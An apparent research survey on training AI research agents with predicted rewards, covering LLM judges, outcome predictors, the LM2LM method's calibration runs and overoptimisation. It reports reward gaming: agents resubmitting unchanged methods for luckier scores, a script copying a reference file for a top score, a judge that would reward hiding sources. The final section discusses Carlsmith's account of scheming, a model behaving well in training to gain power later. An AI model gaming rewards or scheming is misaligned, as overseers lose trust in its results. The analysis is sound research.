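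Prompted LLM judges also have trouble assessing novelty. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026) found that they favoured research questions written by GPT-5.5 that experts often considered narrow or unoriginal. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) found that LLM judges gave nearly every idea a similar, middling novelty rating, and GRPO would magnify the small, mostly meaningless differences that remained. Li and Chen saw a judge treat a citation of earlier work as a sign of low originality, and training on such a judge would reward a policy for hiding its sources.

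### Judges trained on outcomes

These failures mostly involve people and prompted models, which had not learned from large numbers of ideas with known results. Si and colleagues suggest training a reward model on past experiments. Such a model would reward ideas based on their predicted results, unlike Scientific Judge, which learned from citations.

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of ideas to predict which idea in each pair won on more benchmarks. Both ideas in a pair come from the results of the same paper, but the summaries leave out those results. Fine-tuning raised accuracy from about 52% to 77% on 1,585 pairs, each with at least one idea from after the model's training data ended. As with Scientific Judge, an answer counted only if it was right with the ideas in both orders.

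On 45 of the harder pairs of ideas, the system got 29 right, while the majority vote of five experts got 22 right. Counting only the best expert on each topic, chosen after the fact, raises the experts' score to 27. Adding famous labs' names to the losing ideas barely affected the system. It slightly favoured longer descriptions, but still recognised many complicated ideas that didn't work.

A much smaller model can learn the task too. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, trained an eight-billion-parameter model on pairs from public leaderboards. It reached 77.1%, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without special training. But the main test pairs come from the same years as the training pairs, so the model may partly have learned which families of methods won in that period. Leaderboard entries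 also come from different papers, so one method may have scored higher because its team tuned it better.

Training also seems to help outside machine learning. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026), four fine-tuned models classified management articles correctly 55% to 59% of the time, compared with 42% for a majority of experts and an average of 31% for prompted frontier models. Because the articles' labels reflect institutions' verdicts, this is evidence that judges can learn from records of those verdicts, but not that they can predict experimental results.

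The training data for outcome-trained judges, like that for judges trained on citations, contains few ideas that failed completely. The losing ideas in it are usually baselines, and most baselines are published methods that once worked well enough to report. Wen and colleagues therefore also tested their system on 35 unpublished ideas, some written by an AI agent, that researchers had carried out for Si and colleagues' project. It was 63.6% accurate on these ideas. The first reviewers' scores appear to have been less accurate, but the sample is small, and the two studies measured success differently.

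A convincing test would use many ideas that one policy generated for the same goals. An outcome-trained judge, a prompted judge and human reviewers would all rank the ideas before researchers carried out a random sample, including some that were ranked low. Reliably distinguishing an accuracy of 64% from chance would take about 100 independent pairs, or 200 ideas. At the execution study's average of 103 hours per idea, with pay of $20 an hour and a $600 bonus per idea, that would cost about $530,000, excluding computing and reviews. Automated execution could make the test much cheaper where the experiments are small programs.

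None of these studies trained a policy against its judge. Researchers who did so would also have to repeat the test after training, to check for overoptimisation.

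## LM2LM: predicted experiment results corrected by real runs

Lin and colleagues' method, LM2LM, trains one language model to propose better ways of training others. They trained this policy on predicted experiment results, then ran enough of its proposals to check the predictor's accuracy. When the predictor relied on the same records throughout training, it ended up ranking the policy's proposals less accurately than chance. Running about a hundred extra experiments at intervals during training prevented this.

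### How well models predict results

The earlier evidence came from Wen and colleagues, who fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to predict which of two published ideas was better, but not by how much. It was right 77% of the time. The same training raised the older GPT-3.5 Turbo only from 45.0% to 53.7%, so the idea descriptions probably contain no simple clue that gives away the answer. Training GPT-4.1 on its own written-out reasoning didn't help (48%), perhaps because a model that starts near chance writes poor reasoning.

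Wang and colleagues ask for a number instead. They leave the predictor's parameters alone and put records of earlier experiments in its prompt, each listing what somebody changed and how much the result improved. They collected 2,653 records from nine research environments, which took 171,862 GPU-hours to produce. An environment is a starting recipe with a fixed budget and measure, such as pre-training a 153-million-parameter model or making a finished model generate text faster. For experiments that it hadn't seen, Claude Opus 5 made predictions with and without records from the same environment. The table shows the rank correlation between predicted and measured gains, which is 1 if the two orders match and 0 if they are unrelated:

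| Environment | Without records | With records |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training a small OLMo 3 model | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| Pre-training a diffusion language model | 0.46 | 0.78 |
| Distillation for mathematics | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Reinforcement learning for code | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Faster text generation | 0.54 | 0.88 |
| Mean | 0.506 | 0.774 |

If gains follow a bell curve, the means correspond to ordering about 68% and 79% of pairs correctly. Records mattered more than the choice of model. Of 13 models tested on the OLMo environment, the weakest with records (0.64) beat the strongest without them (0.62). More reasoning helped much less than records did. Claude Opus 5 reached 0.65 at the highest effort setting without records and 0.89 at the lowest setting with them.

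The predicted sizes were less accurate than the predicted order. The OLMo environment measures bits per byte, the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of held-out text, so lower is better. Predictions with records were off by an average of 0.020 bits per byte, nearly four times the standard deviation between repeated runs of the same recipe (0.0054). This error matters less for GRPO than it seems, because the algorithm depends on differences within a group.

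Records from other environments also help. Across five pre-training environments, the mean correlation rose from 0.628 to 0.729 when the prompt contained only records from the other four. In two of the five, however, the improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

The same change can help one recipe and hurt another. The recipe for NanoChat, a small open-source language model, already uses Muon, an optimiser (the rule that turns each gradient into a change in the parameters). A nearest-neighbour method predicted the effect of a Muon variant on NanoChat from records of similar changes in the other environments. Most of those changes had helped, so it predicted an improvement of 0.018 bits per byte, but the measured result was 0.036 worse. Claude Opus 5 had predicted 0.035 worse without any records. The records were correct, but using them required knowing what the variant would replace.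 Across all the NanoChat experiments, the nearest-neighbour predictions had a correlation of −0.17 with the measured results, while Claude Opus 5, given the same records, reached 0.71.

### Choosing experiments with a predictor

Such a predictor can help choose which experiments to run. Scoring 16 candidates costs Wang and colleagues about $6.30, while one typical experiment costs about $127. When the predictor chose three of the 16, using records from the same environment reduced the gain lost from missing the best candidate by 58% on average.

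Agents have benefited from this kind of screening too. In *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026), language models chose which candidate solutions an agent should run, and the agent reached its usual 24-hour performance in roughly 15 hours. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, report that their agent converged six times as fast, although the underlying predictions were right for only 61.5% of pairs. *MLE-World* predicts the text that a program would print, including error messages. Its predictions matched the real output for 77.9% of unseen programs, and the agent actually runs a program when the predictor has low confidence or predicts a new best score.

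A screening error usually does little harm. If the predictor overrates a candidate, the agent runs it, sees a poor result and moves on. An error in a reward is more serious because the update makes similar proposals more common, and no experiment is run that would reveal the mistake. Developers accept this risk because reinforcement learning needs far more scores than an agent's search does.

### The cost of running everything

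Lin and colleagues estimate what training on measured results would cost. A fairly ordinary reinforcement learning run has 100 updates, with 32 prompts per update and eight proposals per prompt:

$$100 \times 32 \times 8 = 25{,}600 \text{ proposals}$$

To test one proposal, somebody has to train a language model from scratch. For a model with 486 million parameters and 8 billion tokens of text, this takes about 45 hours on an Nvidia B200 GPU:

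$$25{,}600 \times 45 = 1{,}152{,}000 \text{ GPU-hours}$$

At $14.21 per GPU-hour, the bill comes to more than $16 million, for a model that is tiny by current standards.

The estimate uses one of the more expensive tasks. LM2LM's real runs averaged about 14 GPU-hours. At that rate, running 25,600 proposals would cost about $5 million, still roughly 90 times LM2LM's total cost.

### From a predicted gain to a reward

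LM2LM uses three models. The *proposer*, Qwen3.8-27B, is the policy. It reads a description of a training task and the outcomes of earlier experiments (zero to eight of them at the start of training), then proposes a change to the reference recipe. The *builder*, GPT-6 Astra, turns proposals that don't fit the available settings into working code. The *predictor*, GPT-6 Sol, is a research world model in Wang and colleagues' sense. It uses records of real experiments in its prompt to estimate how much the change would lower the final loss.

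The predictor receives the proposal as a list of settings with their old and new values, so the policy has little room to earn reward through persuasive writing. Judges that read whole abstracts were more vulnerable to this.

Gains have different meanings in different tasks. Repeated runs of the reference recipe vary by about 0.0007 bits per byte in the NanoChat test task and 0.0042 in one of the Qwen3 tasks, so an improvement of 0.004 is impressive in the first and could be luck in the second. Lin and colleagues therefore divide the predicted gain by a scale for each task, and cut off extreme values:

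$$r = \text{clip}\left(\frac{\text{predicted gain}}{\text{task scale}},\ -6,\ 6\right)$$

The task scale is the larger of the standard deviation of three reference runs and a measure of the spread in that task's predictions. Clipping keeps a single extreme prediction from dominating an update.

Further rules penalize proposals that are useless whatever their predicted gain. A proposal that the builder can't implement is invalid and gets −6. A proposal that repeats the reference recipe or an experiment in the prompt gets 1 less than the worst valid proposal in its group. Valid proposals also get a diversity bonus or penalty, depending on how many others in the group change the same aspect of training.

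In an invented group of five, the task scale is 0.004:

| Proposal | Predicted gain | Scaled | Diversity | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: lower the final learning rate | 0.012 | 3.0 | −0.09 | 2.91 |
| B: lower the learning rate along a different curve | 0.010 | 2.5 | −0.09 | 2.41 |
| C: narrow the attention window | 0.008 | 2.0 | +0.17 | 2.17 |
| D: repeat an earlier experiment | 0.016 | – | – | 1.17 |
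| E: a change that the builder can't implement | – | – | – | −6.00 |

A and B both change how the learning rate falls, so they lose a little and C gains a little. The adjustment is too small to change their order, but it would determine the order of proposals with nearly equal predictions. D has the highest predicted gain and still ranks below every valid proposal. The rule is imperfect, though, because E lowers the group's mean to 0.53, so D is above average and the update makes it slightly more likely.

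Lin and colleagues train with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. They don't divide by the group's standard deviation, as in Dr. GRPO, and they discard groups in which every reward is the same. They also omit the usual penalty for diverging from the original model.

The predictor supplies training prompts as well as rewards. Every eight steps, the policy's latest proposals join the pool of earlier experiments used to build its prompts, with predicted gains in place of measured ones. This adds variety with almost no extra compute, but a change that the predictor overrates can then appear in the prompts as a successful experiment.

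### Calibration runs

A predictor can be accurate about the experiments in its records but wrong about the policy's next proposals. Selection makes this worse because training favours the proposal the predictor rates highest. If eight proposals are equally good and the predictor's errors are random with a standard deviation of 1 unit, the highest-rated proposal will look about 1.4 units better than it is, on average.

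Lin and colleagues counter this with *calibration runs*, real experiments that correct the predictor during training. After steps 16, 40 and 64, they run the current policy's highest-rated untested proposals, spread over different tasks. They add the measured gains to the predictor's prompt, then continue training the policy. The predictor is not retrained, but it has more evidence when it scores later proposals.

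LM2LM started with records of 100 real runs and added 31, 38 and 31 more in three rounds, for a total of 200 over 96 training steps. Over the same steps, the predictor scored about 24,600 proposals used in training. These predictions cost about $860, or between three and four cents each, while the real runs cost about $39,000.

### Results on new tasks

Lin and colleagues tested the proposers on ten tasks kept out of training, each with a different model size or training budget from the training tasks. Seven involve autoregressive models, which generate text one token after another, and three involve diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens in varying order. From these tasks they built 78 test prompts with different experimental histories. Each proposer made four proposals per prompt, and Lin and colleagues ran all of them. They counted an invalid proposal as zero gain.

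| Proposer | Average gain, autoregressive (thousandths of a bit per byte) | Harmful proposals, autoregressive | Average gain, diffusion (hundredths of a nat per token) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | −7.94 | 70.4% | −4.18 |
| Qwen3.8-27B with 300 records in its prompt | 4.04 | 40.8% | 4.03 |
| Qwen3.8-27B fine-tuned on 300 records | −12.19 | 71.5% | −3.09 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 6.51 | 52.5% | 1.98 |
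| GPT-6 Sol with 300 records in its prompt | 6.15 | 29.6% | 4.94 |
| LM2LM | 17.06 | 39.2% | 7.10 |

(A nat is a unit like the bit, about 1.44 times as large.)

On the autoregressive tasks, the trained policy's average proposal lowered the loss by about 1.3%, while the untrained model's average proposal raised it. Fine-tuning the same model to imitate the 300 recorded proposals made its proposals on these tasks even worse. Imitating only the successful ones gave an average of −22.95. So a few hundred experiments can be useful evidence for a predictor even when they are too few to learn from by imitation.

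GPT-6 Sol was also the predictor, so the trained policy proposed better changes, on average, than the model whose predictions trained it. This may be because judging a proposal against a list of experiments is easier than thinking of a good proposal. If so, GPT-6 Sol might do better by writing many proposals and submitting those it rates highest, but Lin and colleagues' baselines don't include this.

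LM2LM's average gain of 17.06 depends heavily on tasks from one model family, Qwen3, which supply only 12 of the 60 autoregressive prompts but about four fifths of the average gain. On these tasks, LM2LM gained 67.58, compared with 20.19 for GPT-6 Sol. Without them, LM2LM still leads, but by 4.42 to 3.09. It had the better average on 56.7% of the autoregressive prompts, and on 51.7% when GPT-6 Sol could read 300 records. The two were therefore close on a typical prompt, and LM2LM's lead came from much larger gains on some prompts.

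On NanoChat, LM2LM's average proposal made the model slightly worse (−1.89), and GPT-6 Sol with records beat LM2LM on all 17 prompts. There was little to gain, since no proposer found improvements much larger than the variation between repeated runs. The diffusion results are more even, with an average gain of about 7 in each of the three families.

In a harder test, Lin and colleagues trained another proposer without any tasks or records from the Qwen3 family, then tested it on the Qwen3 prompts. It gained 53.72, compared with 21.63 for GPT-6 Sol reading records from the other families. This is good evidence that the policy had learned something more general than the best settings for its training tasks. However, Qwen3 is not very different from OLMo 3, one of the other families. Their environments share the same training text and ten evaluation tasks, and one kind of optimiser improved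 nearly every recipe in both families when the main version of LM2LM proposed it. The test also covers only 12 prompts from two tasks, and LM2LM beat plain GPT-6 Sol on 62.5% of them.

The total cost was $56,100, including $16,100 for reinforcement learning. Lin and colleagues compare this with $60,000 for the 300 records they gave the baselines. That comparison is weak on autoregressive tasks, because GPT-6 Sol scored slightly higher without the records and so needed no experiments. The $56,100 also excludes the builder's calls to GPT-6 Astra. The saving over full execution, which would cost millions of dollars, is much harder to dispute.

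### What happened without calibration runs

To see what the calibration runs contributed, Lin and colleagues trained a second policy with a predictor that kept its original 100 records. They extended both training runs to 128 steps and gave LM2LM a fourth round of calibration, for 236 real runs in all. At several points they executed each policy's proposals for the 60 autoregressive prompts and compared the measured gains with the predictions:

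| | Fixed records, step 16 | Fixed records, step 128 | LM2LM, steps 16 to 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of proposals in the right order | 72% | 37% | 61–69% |
| Encouraged proposals that were below their group's average | 18% | 55% | 30–36% |

The fixed predictor was good at step 16, and a developer who checked it then would probably have trusted it. By step 128, it put nearly two thirds of pairs in the wrong order. More than half of the proposals it would have reinforced were worse than their group's average, so further training would have tended to make the policy worse.

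The two policies were proposing different things by then, and one set of proposals may have been harder to rank. To control for this, Lin and colleagues used the same predictor to score LM2LM's own proposals twice, changing only its records. At step 96, it ranked 61% of pairs correctly with the updated records and 46% with the original ones, so the records account for the difference.

This is overoptimisation of a predictor of research results, measured against real training runs. Gao and colleagues had measured the effect in an artificial set-up where a second, "gold-standard" reward model stood in for people's true preferences. Gao and colleagues also found that a penalty for straying from the original model didn't measurably improve the true score at a given distance from that model. If that holds for research proposals, restoring the penalty that Lin and colleagues left out wouldn't have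 replaced new experiments.

The gap between predicted and measured rewards followed a similar pattern. It reached about 2 units of the scaled reward by step 96 with fixed records, but was 0.85 with calibration, and the fourth round reduced it to 0.17.

Part of the benefit may come from having more records, because LM2LM's predictor ended with 236 and the fixed one had 100. To test this, Lin and colleagues trained a policy whose predictor had 200 fixed records from the start, the same number of real runs as LM2LM at step 96. Its average gain was 14.76, against 17.06 for LM2LM, which did better on 70% of the prompts. So the timing and choice of experiments probably matter, but a larger fixed set can achieve much of the final score. It isn't clear whether 200 fixed records would have kept the ranking accurate for another 32 steps.

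### The NanoChat batch size

The predictor overestimated the reward for one change to the NanoChat recipe, which alters how many tokens the optimiser processes before each update. The original 100 records contained no experiment on this change. The predictor gave it a reward of between 0.7 and 1.25, but its real reward on the test prompts was about −1.46.

At the start, about 30% of the policy's NanoChat proposals included the change. With fixed records, the share rose to 79% by step 64, as expected when a harmful change keeps earning a positive reward.

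In LM2LM, the change was common enough that seven of the 31 experiments in the first calibration round included it, and five of those did worse than the reference recipe. The predictor then lowered the reward to −1.66. The change's share kept rising for a while, to 45% at step 24, but fell to 8% by step 64. Calibration kept the policy from settling on a bad NanoChat recipe, though it didn't produce a good one. After 96 steps, LM2LM's average NanoChat result was −1.89, compared with −10.84 for the policy with fixed records.

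### Which proposals to run

Lin and colleagues also ran randomly chosen proposals from the current policy instead of the top-rated ones, again with 200 real runs in total. The average gain fell from 17.06 to 10.84, below that of the policy with 200 fixed records.

Random selection was slow to catch the NanoChat change. The first round happened to include no experiments with it, so the predictor kept rewarding it until the second round, after step 40. The policy responded slowly to the correction, and the change's share of NanoChat proposals peaked at 80% at step 48. It had fallen below 3% by step 96, so the delay wasted training but probably explains little of the final score.

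A lucky result in the first random batch did more damage. A change to the attention layers of an OLMo model reduced the loss by 1.43% on one task, and the predictor began to reward the change on other OLMo tasks. By step 96, the change appeared in 53% of the proposals for the OLMo test prompts, although it made the models worse on average there. The OLMo result fell from 7.39 to −6.37.

OLMo accounts for 29 of the 60 autoregressive prompts, so that drop alone lowers the overall average by about 6.7 points, slightly more than the difference between random and top-rated selection. On the other families combined, random selection did marginally better. The 10.84 figure is therefore weaker evidence for top-rated selection than it appears, because another random batch might not have contained that experiment.

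There is still a good argument for running the top-rated proposals. If a misleading record raises the predictions for some change, proposals with that change move to the top of the list, and the next calibration round is likely to test them. Random selection would not prioritize them. A mixture of top-rated and random proposals might work better than either alone, since running only top-rated proposals can't reveal a good idea that the predictor underrates.

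### Correcting the scores instead of the records

Yang and colleagues developed a related method, WMRL, for agents that compete on Kaggle-style tasks. It predicts scores using the same model as the untrained agent. It also runs about 10% of groups for real and uses the pairs of predicted and measured scores to adjust the remaining predictions.

A four-billion-parameter agent trained on real execution reached an average leaderboard percentile of 15.2 on new competitions, and the training took 883 GPU-hours. Training on uncorrected predictions reached 12.9 in 269 GPU-hours, and WMRL reached 16.4 in 286. The ranking was the same for a nine-billion-parameter agent, which reached 18.8 with real execution, 16.1 with uncorrected predictions and 21.6 with WMRL. It isn't clear why a partly predicted reward would beat a fully measured one, and luck in individual training runs may explain some of the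 difference. Still, the results suggest that a modest number of real runs can recover the performance lost by training on predictions alone.

After the adjustment, a proposal with a higher predicted score never scores below one with a lower prediction. The adjustment can therefore shrink exaggerated differences, but it can't correct the order of two proposals that the predictor ranked wrongly. In LM2LM, the new records changed the order itself, as the NanoChat case required. In WMRL, only the groups with real execution can push the policy away from a ranking mistake.

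### Small models and one measure

The reference models in LM2LM's test tasks have between 115 million and 486 million parameters. Lin and colleagues didn't check whether the proposed changes also help much larger models. If one run with a larger model took 10,000 GPU-hours, 100 calibration runs would cost about $14 million, so developers would probably have to calibrate on small models and hope that the results carry over.

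The policy also works within a catalogue of adjustable settings, such as the learning rate schedule, the layout of attention layers and the training objective. It can combine them, choose new values and sometimes propose a new variant, but it can't change the data, the evaluation or the research question. These limits probably make results easier to predict than those of open-ended ideas, because most proposals resemble an earlier experiment.

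Lin and colleagues scored each proposal on its own. They didn't test a full research campaign in which the agent runs a proposal, learns from it and builds on it, so an experiment that fails but reveals why a recipe works gets no credit. The only measure for each task is the final loss, so a change that lowers the loss but makes the model slower to run or harder to fine-tune would still look like a success.

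As in the nanoGPT experiments, no part of the reward measures a proposal's importance. That includes the diversity bonus, which compares a proposal with others in the same group rather than with the scientific literature.

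## Which research tasks need a predicted reward

Lin and colleagues could leave importance out of LM2LM's reward because they had decided beforehand what mattered, namely a lower loss. For many research tasks nobody can make that decision in advance, or nobody can check the outcome in time. Whether developers can reward an agent with measured results depends on four questions:

1. Is there a metric, a number that a program or a trustworthy judge can work out from the finished work?
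2. Is the number available by the end of the rollout, when the training algorithm needs a reward?
3. Can the developers afford to compute it for thousands of rollouts?
4. Does a higher number mean more of what they want?

If every answer is yes, a predictor only adds errors.

When cost is the only obstacle, developers need a predicted result, which they can correct with calibration runs as Lin and colleagues did.

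When there is no metric, or it arrives years late, they lose that remedy and are left with predicted importance or human judgement.

The line between slow and expensive isn't sharp. An experiment that takes three weeks also finishes after the rollout ends, and waiting for one at each of 100 updates would take almost six years. But developers can start a few such experiments, keep training on predicted rewards, and give the results to the predictor when they arrive. In practice, the important distinction is whether developers can learn the true value of some of the policy's own proposals during training.

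Prediction doesn't help when the metric is a poor match for what people want. A perfect predictor of RE-Bench's fine-tuning score would predict a top score for the script that copies the reference file, because that script does get one. Developers have to fix such a metric or add others that measure what it misses.

The table applies the questions to eight kinds of task. Some of the answers are debatable, and better benchmarks or cheaper hardware would change a few of them.

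| Task | Metric? | In time? | Affordable? | Close to the aim? | Suitable reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly: favours leaderboard tuning | Execution |
| Training recipes | Yes | Yes, for small models | Only for short runs | Partly: gains may not carry over to large models | Execution for short runs, otherwise predicted results with calibration runs |
| Reproducing a paper | Mostly, with a rubric and a judge | Yes, if scaled down | Barely | Partly: the paper may be wrong | Execution, graded by a judge |
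| Proving a given statement | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Execution (a proof checker's verdict) |
| Deciding what to prove | No | No | – | – | Predicted importance or human judgement |
| Choosing a research direction | Only citations | No | – | Weakly | Predicted importance or human judgement |
| Reducing a known safety failure | Yes | Yes | Yes, for small models | Partly | Execution, with held-out tests |
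| Other safety proposals | No | Often no | – | – | Human judgement, or a model of it |

Theory takes up two rows because a proof checker can verify a proof but can't judge whether the theorem is worth proving. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) ranks ways of verifying research, with proof checkers such as Lean at the top, then executable tests and physical experiments, and human judgement and models' opinions at the bottom. A checker accepts an argument only if every step follows, so it provides an excellent reward for proving a statement that somebody else has chosen. But it also accepts proofs of trivial theorems, so an agent that chose its own theorems and earned a point for each proof could keep earning points by proving that 2 + 2 = 4, then that 2 + 3 = 5, and so on.

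### Taste in experiments

Developers can score a model's choice of which experiment to run next by running the experiments, even though this choice also seems to be a matter of taste. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates this skill from coding. The model under test describes experiments in words, and a second model, Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on one H100 GPU and reports back. Because the coder is always the same, differences in the final score come mostly from the choice of experiments and the conclusions drawn from them. The eight tasks include choosing pre-training data and modelling human preferences, and each attempt gets 40 GPU-hours.

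The main measure is a compute multiplier. If the best human expert on a task needed all 40 hours to reach a score and the model reached it in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5, the best model, averaged 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) against the best of at least two experts on each task, with 24 experts in all. It probably chooses experiments better than these experts did, at least on tasks with quick and reliable scoring.

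Cost is the only thing that would rule out this score as a training reward. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including GPU time, so the 25,600 rollouts in Lin and colleagues' estimate would cost about $7.2 million. Even if the policy were free to run, the GPU time could cost as much as $2.6 million.

Predicted results could replace most of those runs. Jaffe and Sherburn measured how well models predict results. For each of 1,173 experiments, they gave each model a description of the experiment and the scores of earlier experiments from the same run. Guessing that the score wouldn't change from the previous experiment gave an average scaled error of 0.61, while random variation alone would cause an error of at least 0.21. The models have closed about half of the gap between these two errors. That is useful for choosing experiments, but a policy trained on such predictions would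 need calibration runs.

Jaffe and Sherburn also tested agents that couldn't see the metric. On four tasks, they removed the validation set and told the model that a hidden score existed, but not how it was computed. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant, and the experts used for comparison had been able to see their validation scores. Still, halving seems plausible. Both models had to build their own test sets, and Opus 4.5's, mostly taken from its training data, often predicted the hidden score poorly. An agent trained only on tasks with a visible score would get no practice at building its own test sets, which researchers have to do all the time.

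The problem is still given in advance. Jaffe and Sherburn count choosing worthwhile problems as part of research taste but don't measure that skill. A high score also doesn't require new ideas. They had a model classify 540 of the final submissions, and it found no component that was new to the literature, though it found none in the experts' submissions either.

Choosing projects has no comparable test. *TastyBench*, an earlier attempt to measure project choice, used the rate at which papers gather citations, which its researchers suspected was a flawed proxy.

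### Alignment failures with a benchmark

Alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend, includes tasks of both kinds. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten failures that already have public benchmarks, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy (giving in to a user's false beliefs). They built research agents from Claude Opus 4.8 and had five at a time work on reducing one failure in a small open model.

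Each agent proposes a training method, trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, receives a score, and shares the result with the other four. The score combines three to five benchmarks. For each one, Chen and colleagues work out how much of the distance to a perfect score the method has closed:

$$\text{share closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

The score is the geometric mean of the fraction of the gap to 1.0 that a method closes on each benchmark. Suppose a method raises one benchmark from 0.40 to 0.70 and another from 0.60 to 0.68. It has closed 50% of the first gap and 20% of the second, so it scores about 32%. If the second benchmark hadn't improved, the score would have been zero, so an agent can't succeed by overfitting one benchmark. Methods that clearly harmed the model's general knowledge, mathematics or instruction-following were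 excluded, whatever their score.

The metric is therefore quick and needs few resources, and Chen and colleagues checked whether it was close to what they wanted. They tried the best methods on a benchmark the agents had never seen, in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. The top method beat the untreated model on the unseen benchmark for all ten failures, and most of the other tests gave similar results. But when agents optimised a single benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise.

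For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to develop an idea. Their ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. But the agents had the large advantage of being able to see results and revise, which the researchers couldn't do. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so luck inflates it. The study suggests that, when an experiment takes half an hour, a great deal of trial and error can make up for not knowing in advance what will work. It isn't good evidence that the agents have better ideas than experienced researchers.

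Chen and colleagues used the scores to guide a search and never updated the agents' parameters. Reinforcement learning on the same scores would create more pressure to exploit their flaws. Of the 1,601 methods, 39 involved cheating, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. Only one cheating attempt, a lucky rerun of a method that already worked, reached the top three methods for its failure. A policy trained on these scores could learn to do such reruns routinely.

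The same four questions explain where the approach stops working. New or rare failures have no benchmark. Other failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, which makes each test too slow. For these slow failures, Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to forecast whether a method will work, so that researchers run only the promising ones. The forecast is of an experiment's result, and real runs could correct it. For failures nobody has seen yet, they suggest forecasting what might go wrong from a new model's training and from failures in its predecessors. Researchers can check those forecasts against later models, but probably not while the forecasts are serving as a reward.

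### Safety proposals without one

Much of safety research has no benchmark to optimise. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) gives the examples of forecasting the risks of future AI systems and detecting deception, which depends on working out what a model believes and intends. Its test therefore uses the judgement of experienced researchers as the right answer.

Ten researchers scored 135 model-written proposals from 1 to 5, discussed them in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues kept only the pairs of proposals that a researcher had scored at least two points apart and judged with strong confidence after discussion. For the 92 pairs that remained, they estimate that other researchers agree with the chosen proposal 77% of the time.

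The best model in August 2026, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. Each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so this is barely better than guessing. The other models were indistinguishable from chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models on general agent benchmarks.

Such a judge looks less useful for training than its overall accuracy of 60% suggests, because GRPO compares only proposals from the same prompt. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different prompts. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same set-up, it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that shared a prompt. Eighteen pairs is a small sample, and part of the problem may be easy to fix. Models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the prompt, and hiding the prompt raised their accuracy on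 these pairs by 17 points. Without that fix, the reward might have pushed the policy towards worse proposals.

The 77% also doesn't measure how reliable human judgement would be as a reward, because it applies to pairs chosen for having a clear winner. A GRPO group would contain many proposals of similar quality, and experts' preferences among those may be close to random. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* also objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

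More time might resolve some of the disagreement. Baig and colleagues analysed the discussions and attributed 17% of disagreements to one person misreading the proposal and 9% to not knowing about earlier work. Another 23% came from different empirical expectations, such as how well a technique would generalise. Experiments could settle some of those, so some apparent disputes about importance are really about results. But 21% came from giving different weights to importance, tractability and novelty, which experiments can't settle.

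Human judgement is less expensive than running the experiments. The researchers spent 90 minutes scoring the 15 proposals for five prompts and 60 minutes discussing them, which is ten minutes per proposal for each person. At $150 an hour, the rate Chen and colleagues paid their researchers, having one person judge each of 25,600 proposals would cost about $640,000, compared with the $16 million that Lin and colleagues estimated for running everything. Developers could also have people judge only a sample of the policy's latest proposals and use the verdicts to correct a reward model. Unlike a calibration run, this would keep the reward model close to expert opinion, and expert opinion of unexecuted ideas was a poor guide in the study where researchers carried them out.

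### What a reward for distant importance teaches

An agent trained on predicted impact receives its reward as soon as the predictor scores its proposal, so the idea's actual impact years later can't affect the update. Training therefore favours proposals that the predictor scores highly, even if the ideas turn out to have little impact.

This leaves open what goals, if any, the agent will learn. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, asks whether AI systems might behave well during training in order to gain power later, which would require them to care about outcomes that come too late to affect their training. Carlsmith defines the *incentivised episode* as, roughly, the period after an action in which its consequences can still influence the training update. If an agent is rewarded for the gold coins it collects in ten minutes, its episode lasts ten minutes. Training gives it no incentive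 to care about coins after that, but it could still learn to want as many coins as possible for ever, because that goal can earn the same reward during the episode as wanting coins only for those ten minutes.

Rewarding predicted impact keeps the training episode very short, even when the impact itself would take decades. Carlsmith discusses a similar case, in which a company rewards an AI system today for actions that look likely to raise the company's long-run profits. The system may learn only to pursue the reward. But if the people judging it are good enough, pursuing long-run profit could be the best way to earn the reward, and training would then push the system towards that goal. A perfect forecaster would produce the same training updates as waiting for the real outcome. Carlsmith mentions prediction as one way that developers could end up with long-horizon agents despite short episodes.

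Existing judges are far from that limit. Scientific Judge gave a paper credit for "brand power", so an agent that cared only about real importance would earn less reward than one that tailored its writing to the judge. A more accurate predictor would reduce that difference. Better prediction is desirable for almost every other reason, but it might increase the pressure towards agents that care about the distant future.

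The effect of that pressure depends on how the model generalises, because many goals fit the same training rewards and the rewards don't determine which one it learns. A policy that only writes a single abstract, like Scientific Thinker, may have learned a style of writing and no goal at all. The worry is greater for agents that plan, use tools and know they are in training.

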